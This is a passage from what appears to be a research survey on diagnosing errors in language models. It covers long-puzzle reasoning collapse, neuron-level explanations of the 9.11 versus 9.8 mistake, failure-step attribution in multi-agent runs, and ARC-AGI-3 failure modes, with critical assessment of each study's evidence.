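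| Moves | Accuracy from the formula | Accuracy with a constant 0.3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |
| 400 | 3% | 30% |

Accuracy stays almost perfect at first and then drops quickly, although the model works in the same way throughout.

This explanation also weakens one of Shojaee and colleagues' replies. To rule out random sampling as the cause of the collapse, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, and it still collapsed. But the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise before the program picks a token, so removing the randomness would not prevent them.

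Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks, including list reversal and several kinds of arithmetic, with about 200,000 prompts in all. The formula fitted the results well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed a method, the results followed the formula.

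The good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism. A version in which the standard deviation grows with √c, as it would if the errors were unrelated, fits equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer growth with c because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition with a prescribed method, q is 0.56, which can't be a number of competing tokens.

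They also inferred the attention errors from accuracy, without measuring attention. In their most direct test, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labels each digit with its place value. With this prompt, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary one. The labels may have helped the model attend to the right digits, but the new prompt also divided the calculation into more written steps.

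### Errors that length does not explain

Checker Jumping needs far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi, so accumulated errors are a less likely cause of failure there. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for both puzzles and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Different models had trouble with different moves.

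Taking several votes on each move corrects occasional errors but not consistent ones. With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved none of the puzzles with 15 checkers of each color, but 96% of the longer puzzles with 16. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and it solved all the puzzles of both sizes.

In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the shortest 10-disk solution, so if the model was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. This is better evidence of a change in reasoning than the collapse itself, since neither a constant error rate nor Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts it. The size of the puzzle may have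 changed how the model approached it, which would also fit the shorter reasoning on the largest puzzles.

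## Explaining arithmetic mistakes from neurons and internal features

Many language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. This mistake takes only a few tokens, unlike a failed puzzle solution with hundreds of moves, so researchers can look for its cause inside the network.

In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B's written reasoning compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers and concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to tokenization, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the target model in all the main experiments below, gets the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 wrong but correctly answers that 3.4 is larger than 3.25.

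### Describing neurons automatically

Transluce, an independent research lab, released a tool called Monitor in October 2024 and used it to search the model's neurons for the cause of arithmetic mistakes. A neuron is one unit in a layer's MLP, the component that transforms the numbers at each position in the text, and it has one activation per token. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, too many for people to examine, so Monitor relies on descriptions of them written by a language model.

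*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce produced its neuron descriptions. Transluce ran Llama on a large collection of chats and web pages and kept the passages that activated each neuron most. A language model read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a description. It did this 25 times per neuron. A second model, the simulator, then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on new passages. Transluce scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

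OpenAI's earlier *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Most of its descriptions scored poorly, and people wrote better ones. On 100 of Llama's neurons, Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.61 for automatic descriptions and 0.55 for a human expert's. The automatic method had an advantage, because it had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert made about three, and because the simulator used to score the descriptions had been trained on automatic ones. With a simulator that lacked this training, the scores were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

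The descriptions cost less than 5 cents per neuron and have since become common. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for exploring the insides of models, announced in November that it covers 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

The scores are a limited guide when explaining errors, because 20 of the 25 passages used to score a description are ones that activate the neuron most. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with a strong influence on an answer can be less active than they are on those passages, so their descriptions may not fit the text being explained. They also found "Bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

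The choice of score affects which descriptions rank highest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only for pets. Recall, the share of the neuron's active cases that a description covers, is perfect for "animal", even though that description is too broad. Precision, the share of the cases covered by a description in which the neuron is active, is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow.

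### Monitor and the Bible verses

Monitor also gives each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributed to a particular part of the answer. A language model then groups the influential neurons by their descriptions. For the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, the groups included neurons for the September 11 attacks, Bible verses and gravity. The first two may explain why the model called 9.11 larger, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The gravity neurons presumably respond to 9.8, the acceleration of a falling object in meters per second squared.

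Users can test such an explanation by turning down all the neurons that match a description. Transluce did this with the suspicious groups. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that this reduced the error rate by 21%, apparently meaning 21 percentage points.

This is evidence that some of these neurons contribute to the error. But the question has only two possible answers, so if turning down neurons just made the model guess, half of its wrong answers would become right. The 21-point gain is convincing only if turning down the same number of unrelated neurons has a much smaller effect and the model still gets other comparisons right.

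A user of Monitor describes a similar repair in a comment on Transluce's launch letter. Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The user found active neurons for currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a single question with few likely answers.

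### The same error in attention heads

Sandoval studied the error in a different part of the network and found that it depends on the format of the prompt. Llama answered correctly when the word "Answer:" followed the question. It answered incorrectly when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", and it was nearly always wrong in its standard chat format.

To find the cause, Sandoval used activation patching, copying activations from a run with the working format into a run with the Q&A format:

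| Copied activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Entire output of layer 10 | Incoherent text |
| Output of the MLP in layer 10 | No repair |
| Output of all 32 attention heads in layer 10 | Correct answer |
| Attention output of layer 9 or 11 | No repair |
| Any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 | Correct answer |
| Up to 7 even-numbered heads, or any number of odd-numbered ones | No repair |

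Copying the attention output of layer 10 in the opposite direction made the model give the wrong answer in the format where it had been right. If these results are right, attention in layer 10 is part of the cause of the error. Sandoval goes further and concludes that the even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison and the odd-numbered heads do other things.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, and swapping two heads along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so it isn't obvious why training would separate even heads from odd ones. The evidence is also inconsistent. Sandoval reports testing every combination of up to 16 even or 16 odd heads 50 times, which would take more than 6.5 million runs, but elsewhere the paper reports more than 3,000 trials and a total computing time of four to five hours. One figure shows each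 even-numbered head fixing the error alone, although the text says that seven of them together can't.

The evidence for the repair is weaker than its success in 1,000 of 1,000 runs suggests. Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, so the runs should be identical and amount to one result. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers, and in the Q&A format the model got three of them right without the repair. It got the fourth pair, 10.9 and 10.11, wrong, and the repair failed to fix it. Sandoval counts success on four of five pairs, including the original, but the repair worked on only one of the two pairs that needed it.

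The patch also copies activations to the wrong words. Sandoval matched activations by position, starting from the first token, but the "Q:" at the start shifts all the later words. The patch may still change the answer, but it is harder to argue that it does so by restoring a correct comparison of the two numbers.

#### Do the two accounts conflict?

Sandoval also tried to fix the error by changing neuron activations, and failed. Sandoval took eight neurons that were more active in the failing chat format than in the working one, and moved their activations toward the values from a correct run. Seven of the eight already had almost the same values as in the correct run, so there was little to change. Transluce chose neurons by their descriptions and their influence on the answer, and turned down whole groups of them. Because the methods differ in these ways, Sandoval's failure is little evidence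 about whether Transluce's method works.

The two accounts may describe parts of one process. Attention in layer 10 could carry information about the format, which would change how much weight later layers give to dates or verses. Sandoval's measurements are compatible with this. One neuron that responds to "9.11" had an activation of 1.68 in the working format and 1.80 in the failing one. If such neurons are about equally active either way, their activity alone can't explain why the answer changes. Patching layer 10 would directly test whether it affects how much the neurons for dates and verses influence the answer. If the explanation is right, their influence should fall.

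#### Do current models still make the error?

The documented cases come mostly from small or old models. Sandoval reports error rates of 70% for Llama-3.1-70B, 25% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Gemma-2B, all in their chat versions. These figures are rough at best, since ten runs per model can't produce a rate of 25% or 5%. Today's frontier models are much better at mathematics and probably answer this question correctly. One correct answer would be weak evidence, though, because Llama gets it right in one format and wrong in another.

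### A graph for each reasoning step

Monitor starts from an answer that someone already knows to be wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) tests whether the network's internal activity can be used to identify which steps are wrong. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages.

First, they replace the MLP in each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to produce nearly the same output from units that are easier to interpret. Each transcoder has 131,072 of these units, called features, but only 128 can be active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several.

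Next, they build an attribution graph for each step in the chain of thought. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another. The program traces these influences backward from the output and drops the weakest. The graph only approximates what happened in Llama, because the transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs exactly.

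The third stage reduces the graph to a fixed list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are, how many edges the graph has and how far the input is from the output. Finally, a classifier trained on labeled examples uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

#### How well it detects wrong steps

Zhao and colleagues used Llama's solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

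| Test problems | Best other method | CRV, trained on the same task | CRV, trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 59% | 76% | 62% (arithmetic), 46% (GSM8K) |
| Arithmetic | 76% | 92% | 70% (Boolean), 55% (GSM8K) |
| GSM8K | 63% | 70% | 57% (arithmetic), 44% (Boolean) |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or raw activations. None checked the written step itself, though a calculator could do this almost perfectly for arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a way to study errors and consider it too computationally intensive for everyday checking.

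CRV is also less useful than its AUROC of 92% suggests, because errors are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps are wrong, or 120 in 10,000. To catch 95% of these errors (114), CRV would also flag 37% of the correct steps (about 3,660), so about 97% of its alarms would be false.

The weak transfer between tasks is evidence that the graph contains no general sign of bad reasoning. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 65% on Boolean problems, 91% on arithmetic and 71% on GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each. It may partly be learning which calculations are difficult. CRV kept its advantage over other methods when Zhao and colleagues compared expressions with the same number of operations, but these expressions can still differ in the size of their numbers.

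The shape of the graph mattered less than the activity and influence of its features. The AUROC for arithmetic fell from 92% to 91% without the measures of shape, such as density and path length, and to 88% without the measures of activity and influence.

Zhao and colleagues build the graph at the last token of a step, after the model has written the error, so the graph may show the result of the error rather than how the model made it. A graph built just before the step is a fairer basis for claims about causes. When they used this earlier graph, the AUROC fell to 86% for arithmetic and 69% for Boolean problems but stayed at 70% for GSM8K. These results are still well above chance, so some of the signal is present before the model writes the step.

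Other researchers have since used attribution graphs in similar ways. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies them to the correctness of code. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and found that correct answers had deeper, denser graphs than wrong ones.

#### Two corrected errors

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In one, Llama was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication as wrong. The graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147.

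The second problem was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly calculated 41 but then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. When the researchers increased the activation of a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

These repairs show that changing one feature can change the course of a solution, but they are weaker evidence that the feature represents multiplication as an operation. The first wrong step began with the word "Multiply", and the corrected one began with "Add". A feature in the last layer affects the next token directly, so it may just make the word "Multiply" more likely. Preventing the model from writing that word would be a useful comparison. The model later multiplied 7 by 21 in the corrected solution, so either the researchers had stopped suppressing the feature by then, or the model can multiply without it.

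Two successes also don't show how often such repairs work. A better test would apply the same procedure to several hundred flagged steps, change randomly chosen features for comparison, and count how many correct solutions the procedure makes wrong.

### Why a repair does not confirm the label

Interventions can show that a neuron's activity was necessary or sufficient for an error on a particular input, but they don't test whether the neuron's label is accurate. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the label "is not the evidence by itself".

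Suppose a neuron labeled "Bible verses" is active for any numbering with separate parts, including verses, contract sections and software versions. In all of these, 9.11 comes after 9.8. Switching the neuron off would fix the comparison equally well despite the inaccurate label, but it would be wrong to attribute the mistake to Bible verses in particular. The fix depends on how the neuron affects the answer, which the label doesn't describe because it is based on the texts that activate the neuron most.

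Features can also match a concept well without having the expected effect. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do interpretability research, several agents found features that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features reliably steered the model's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures how specific an intervention is by dividing its effect on the intended feature by its average effect on all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the intervention affects the intended feature about as much as it affects the others on average.

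Even an intervention with exactly the predicted effect can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", with an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to the output. A search for a direction in the model's activations can combine this neuron with the activations that control the verb. Copying the combined value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if gender determined whether the verb was singular or plural.

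Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their result shows that an explanation can pass an intervention test even when the model never uses the proposed connection. The result concerns methods that search for a suitable direction, so it doesn't directly apply to switching off a single neuron.

Better labels would have to cover both what activates a feature and what the feature does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes a score based on the effects of interventions, which can explain some features that the usual scores miss. Arithmetic may be especially hard to label. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini group and name the features in attribution graphs. For questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model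 found a group for the intermediate step, here Texas, in 97 of 100 cases. For arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture known structure.

Altered questions could also test the explanation based on dates and Bible verses. No month has 79 days, and no book of the Bible has a verse 9:79. If those associations cause the error, the model should do better at comparing 9.8 with 9.79 than with 9.11. If the model instead compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, it should get both comparisons wrong.

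## Finding the decisive wrong step in long reasoning and agent runs

The mistake about 9.11 and 9.8 is easy to locate, but a wrong answer at the end of a long run may come from a mistake dozens of steps earlier, and someone has to find that step before looking for its cause. This problem is common with agents, language models that act through tools such as a web browser and often work in teams with separate roles. In *failure attribution*, a person or an LLM judge reads the record of a failed run and names the decisive step, the earliest wrong step that caused the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists failure attribution for long runs among the field's open problems.

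### Right agent, wrong step

In this invented run, four agents have to find the price of museum tickets for two adults and three children:

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the adult and child prices |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds the adult price, $20 |
| 3 | Searcher | Takes the child price, $8, from last year's page (it is now $10) |
| 4 | Searcher | Passes on both prices |
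| 5 | Checker | Should compare the prices with the current page, but approves them without opening it |
| 6 | Calculator | 2 × 20 + 3 × 8 = $64 |

The right total is $70. If the Searcher had opened the current page at step 3, the later steps would have produced that total, so step 3 is the natural choice for the decisive step.

Researchers score attribution methods by step accuracy, the share of runs in which the method names the labeled step, and agent accuracy, the share in which the step it names belongs to the labeled agent. A method that names step 4 has the right agent but the wrong step, so the developer would check a harmless message instead of the outdated page. The right agent is also easier to find by chance. The Searcher has three of the six steps, so randomly picking a step finds the right agent half the time but the right step only 17% of the time.

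### Who&When

Most later work builds on Who&When (2025), a benchmark of 184 failed runs. In each run, experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step. Of these, 126 are fairly short runs by automatically assembled teams, and 58 are longer runs by a hand-designed team.

Who&When introduced three ways of prompting an LLM judge. In the all-at-once strategy, the judge reads the whole transcript and names a step. In the step-by-step strategy, it receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one it labels the decisive error. In binary search, it picks the half of the transcript that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left. For a run of 120 steps, all-at-once needs 1 call, step-by-step needs up to 120, and binary search needs about 7. But a single wrong choice in binary search discards the half that contains the error. A judge that picks the correct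 half 80% of the time would get seven choices in a row right only 21% of the time.

The first scores were low. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent accuracy of 51 to 54% and a step accuracy of about 13% for GPT-4o when it read the whole run at once.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) reports a step accuracy of 52% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the short runs and 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. Claude Opus 5 had the highest agent accuracy on both, with 67% on the short runs and 82% on the long ones. These percentages are out of 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 in step accuracy on the long runs by a single run.

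Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that larger models do better, although the researchers see no clear benefit from size. On the short runs, step accuracy was 8 to 22% for seven small open-weight models and 43 to 52% for five commercial ones. On the long runs, it was 0 to 11% for the small models and 25 to 39% for the commercial ones.

### Giving the judge the whole record

The decisive step is hard to find partly because the judge reads only some of the record. The Who&When transcripts contain what the agents wrote, but not the full instructions and messages they received. In the museum run, such a transcript might show only "child ticket: $8", which looks reasonable, and leave out the page text that would reveal the old date. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers can't reliably find the decisive step from the outputs alone.

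TraceElephant is a set of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, outputs and system settings. The runs come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, Magentic-One, which has a fixed team, and SWE-Agent, a single agent for programming. GPT-4o, with tools for looking up individual steps, identified the decisive wrong step in 17% of runs from the outputs alone and 30% from the full records. The paper highlights this as a 76% improvement, which is relative. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose less, from 54% to 66%.

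Early mistakes remained the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look fine until a search based on it fails, while a late mistake often leaves an error message or an obvious contradiction nearby.

Complete records can also be too long for a judge to read. For runs that exceed even the largest context windows, *SAFARI* (2026) gives the judge tools to search the record and read it in parts.

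### Many narrow questions: AgentScope

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, split the question of which step was decisive into many narrower ones. Their system, AgentScope, first has an LLM annotate each step with its purpose, action and result, and link the steps that depend on one another. It then uses a separate prompt to check for each of ten types of failure, such as an action that doesn't fit the purpose of the step before it. Finally, the LLM reviews the suspected failures and picks the one that best explains the bad outcome. The whole process took about 25 seconds for a run of 4 steps and 750 seconds, with 242 LLM calls, for a run of 120.

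Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on AgentErrata, a dataset of 303 failed runs that they made by inserting a fault at a known step in each of a set of successful runs. With GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, AgentScope named the exact step in 28 to 31% of the runs, compared with 2 to 4% for a plain LLM judge that read the whole run at once. The plain judge barely narrowed down the location. With GPT-4o, it came within three steps of the fault in 21% of the runs and named the exact step in 2%. If those 21% had been spread evenly over the seven steps in that range, it would have named the exact step in 3% of the runs.

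Other comparisons are less favorable to AgentScope. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the step-by-step strategy reached 18% on the same dataset, about half of AgentScope's 33 to 35%. The dataset also suits AgentScope, because the inserted faults belong to the ten types it checks for. On Who&When, AgentScope clearly beat both simple strategies with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5.1 it did about as well as the step-by-step strategy.

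### Why scores from different datasets can't be compared

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on four benchmarks. These are its step accuracies:

| Runs | Random guess | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 16% | 27% | 32% |
| Who&When, long | 6% | 18% | 19% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 15% | 29% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 8% | 16% |
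| AFTraj-2K | 11% | 19% | 54% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 33% | 64% |

Scores depend heavily on the dataset, so a new method with 50% on one benchmark may be worse than an old one with 25% on another. Run length explains some of the variation, since a random guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer steps to choose from. It can't explain all the variation, because scores differ between AFTraj-2K and the Captain-Agent runs even though random guessing does about equally well on both.

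How the failures were produced probably matters too. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting a fault. Jin and colleagues trained a small network, ReCast, on labeled runs from this benchmark, and it correctly identified the decisive wrong step in 91% of the separate test runs. A score this high may partly reflect the network learning to recognize how inserted faults differ from the surrounding text.

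### Learning from failed runs without step labels

Developers often know that a run failed but not where. SOAP, a method introduced in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tries to learn from such runs. It passes each transcript through an open-weight model and computes an embedding of every step from the model's activations. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the main directions in which the embeddings vary should reflect ordinary behavior. SOAP selects a range of these directions and gives a high error score to steps whose embeddings project only weakly onto them.

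These scores tend to point too late. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spent later steps on failed attempts to recover. Such attempts can look more abnormal than the click that made them necessary. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to earlier steps. If Sᵢ is the error score of step i, its final score is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γ · (Σ wᵢₜ Sₜ) / (Σ wᵢₜ),

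where both sums run over the later steps t. The weight wᵢₜ is the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues intend the formula to promote steps that abnormal later steps depend on strongly, but it doesn't quite do this. If every later step gives 50% of its attention to step A and 1% to step B, dividing by Σ wᵢₜ cancels the difference, so A and B get the same bonus. They divide by this sum so that early steps don't get a larger bonus just because more steps follow them. Dividing by the number of later steps would do that and keep the difference.

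SOAP still did better than every other method that used the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on all five sets of runs in the study. On Who&When, its step accuracy was 48% on short runs and 34% on long ones, compared with 40% and 22% for the next best method. However, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did use step labels for a fifth of the runs to choose the model layer, the range of directions and γ. For the long Who&When runs, that means about 12 labeled runs for tuning and 29 for the test.

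### Inside a model that does the task

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain more information about the decisive step than its answer does. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that score each step with a weighted sum of the activations at its end and predict the step with the highest score. On the short Who&When runs, probes on the seven small models had a step accuracy of 37 to 48%, compared with 11 to 24% for the best prompting strategy for each model. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

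The name is too strong. The probes were trained on labeled steps, but the prompted models were not. Activations also contain information about a step's position and the agent's role, and both help predict the label. Always naming the first step scores 16% on the short runs in Jin and colleagues' tests. A probe could therefore do fairly well by learning where the labels tend to fall, without any information about the mistake. Training a classifier on position and role alone would show how much of the 37 to 48% comes from those two features.

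Zheng and colleagues also tried to transfer the information to the model's answer with an intervention called grafting. They used labeled runs to find attention heads that focus on the decisive step when the model is about to answer. They then looked for heads that strongly influence which step number the model writes. In a new run, grafting selects a step by a vote across the first group of heads, then changes the output of the second group to make that step's number more likely. Grafting beat all the prompting strategies for every small model. For Qwen 7B on the short runs, step accuracy rose from 14% to 30%.

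Grafting needs no label for the run it is applied to, so the heads carry usable information. But finding those heads required labels, and the intervention steers the answer toward their vote, so the result is weak evidence that the model had already identified the right step and failed to report it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52% on the same runs with prompting alone, higher than any probe on the small models.

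### Signs of failure in a single chain of thought

A model working alone on a mathematics problem can also go wrong long before its final answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got wrong. They split each solution into paragraphs and had Gemini 3 Pro mark those with an error that prevented a correct answer, with some human checking. More than 85% of the points where the reasoning turned from valid to invalid were in the first 30% of the text.

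The model's uncertainty also rose sharply at these points. Zhu and colleagues measured it by entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. With base-2 logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.08. High entropy means that the model could easily have continued differently.

The errors appear early partly because Zhu and colleagues measure their position as a percentage of the solution's length. A mistake in paragraph 12 of a 20-paragraph solution comes 60% of the way through. If the model instead writes another 40 paragraphs after the mistake, trying to make the result work, the same mistake comes 23% of the way through. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong solutions were much longer, mainly because of what the model wrote after the error. Counting paragraphs from the beginning would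 avoid this problem.

They also had the model continue several times from the last valid paragraph. In more than 20% of the failures, at least one new continuation reached the right answer, so the model could solve the problem but had taken a wrong turn. In the others, every continuation failed even though it started before the marked error, so that error may not have been decisive. The problem may have been too hard for such a small model.

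*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes committed failures, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never really settles. To tell them apart, the researchers trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from the model's uncertainty over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens, and compared it with one that used the whole text. If a model's failures on a benchmark are mostly committed, some early portion should predict them better than the full text, because the later tokens only add noise. If they mostly involve persistent uncertainty, the full text should predict them best.

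These predictions held for 20 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark. A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This can reveal persistent uncertainty, but it may miss committed failures, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

The figure of 20 out of 23 is less impressive than it sounds. Thoria and colleagues define the two types by whether an early portion beats the full text and then test the same thing, so most possible results would fit one type or the other. They also compare the full text with the best of six early portions, which will often come out ahead by luck because the scores are noisy. The result describes a model's failures on a benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't classify an individual wrong answer or identify the mistake in it.

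### What would have happened otherwise

As Jin and colleagues restate the definition from Who&When, a step is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, everything before it unchanged and the rest rerun. The goal is to find the earliest such step. However, the experts who labeled Who&When worked from the transcripts, and according to Bi and colleagues they typically marked the first mistake, which a capable agent may later correct.

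Even a perfect rerun wouldn't identify the wrong step in every case, so someone still has to decide what each agent should have done. The museum run would have succeeded if the Planner had written "use only this year's price page" at step 1. Read literally, the definition therefore makes step 1 the earliest decisive error, although there was nothing wrong with it.

Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the museum run, this is step 5, because the Checker's job was to catch the Searcher's mistake. This rule also requires judgment, since the Calculator could in principle have opened the page at step 6. AgentScope picks the failure that best explains the outcome, which could be step 3 or step 5. Bi and colleagues think this is why AgentScope gains so little on Who&When with GPT-5.1, since many of its answers were later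 steps in the same chain of errors.

It is therefore unsurprising that people disagree, as Yeadon and colleagues' annotators did about physics solutions. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. But Chen and colleagues also report that the three annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labeled before the discussion.

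*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three experts read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked 56%. The experts could mark several steps per run, so they may have agreed more often on the most important one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of the right strategy, such as whether to search the web or write code first, and others may be oversights.

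The MP-Bench study concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look bad by accepting only one step as correct. Its evidence is that models rank the steps in roughly the same order as the experts. On the long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranking scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. This shows that the models' choices are sensible, but the study changed the runs, the labels and the scoring all at once. Measuring how much the single label matters would require scoring the same answers on the same runs both ways.

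Some researchers do rerun the task. *AgenTracer* (2026) creates its labels by replaying failed runs with changes and by inserting faults. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an LLM proposes up to three suspect steps, corrects the input to each and restarts the run from there. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. They check only whether the agents' behavior improves over the next three steps, partly because many runs would fail later even after a correction. The test therefore doesn't show whether the correction would have saved the run.

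Inserted faults provide firmer labels, because the original run succeeded without them. But agents behave differently from run to run, so a single rerun can make a harmless change look decisive, much as chance could distort the results of TRUE's edits. The effect of a step t is better measured as a difference between two success rates:

effect(t) = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t left as it was).

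If the museum team succeeds in 18 of 20 reruns with the right page at step 3 and in 4 of 20 with the old page, the estimated effect is 70 percentage points. The 4 successes would be runs in which the Checker did its job. Repeating the measurement at step 5 would show how much of the failure was due to the Checker, without having to decide which of the two steps was the decisive one.

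## How far a model's written reasoning explains its failures

An LLM judge reads what the target model wrote to find the decisive step in a failed run, and ErrorMap reads it to sort wrong answers. Both can find the cause of a failure only if the text contains it, as it apparently did in some runs of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Three failure modes in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of abstract reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test has 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, along with their written reasoning, and found three common failure modes.

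Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. By step 4, Opus had identified the action that turned the container, and by step 6 the one that poured paint, but it never combined the two, and it scored zero.

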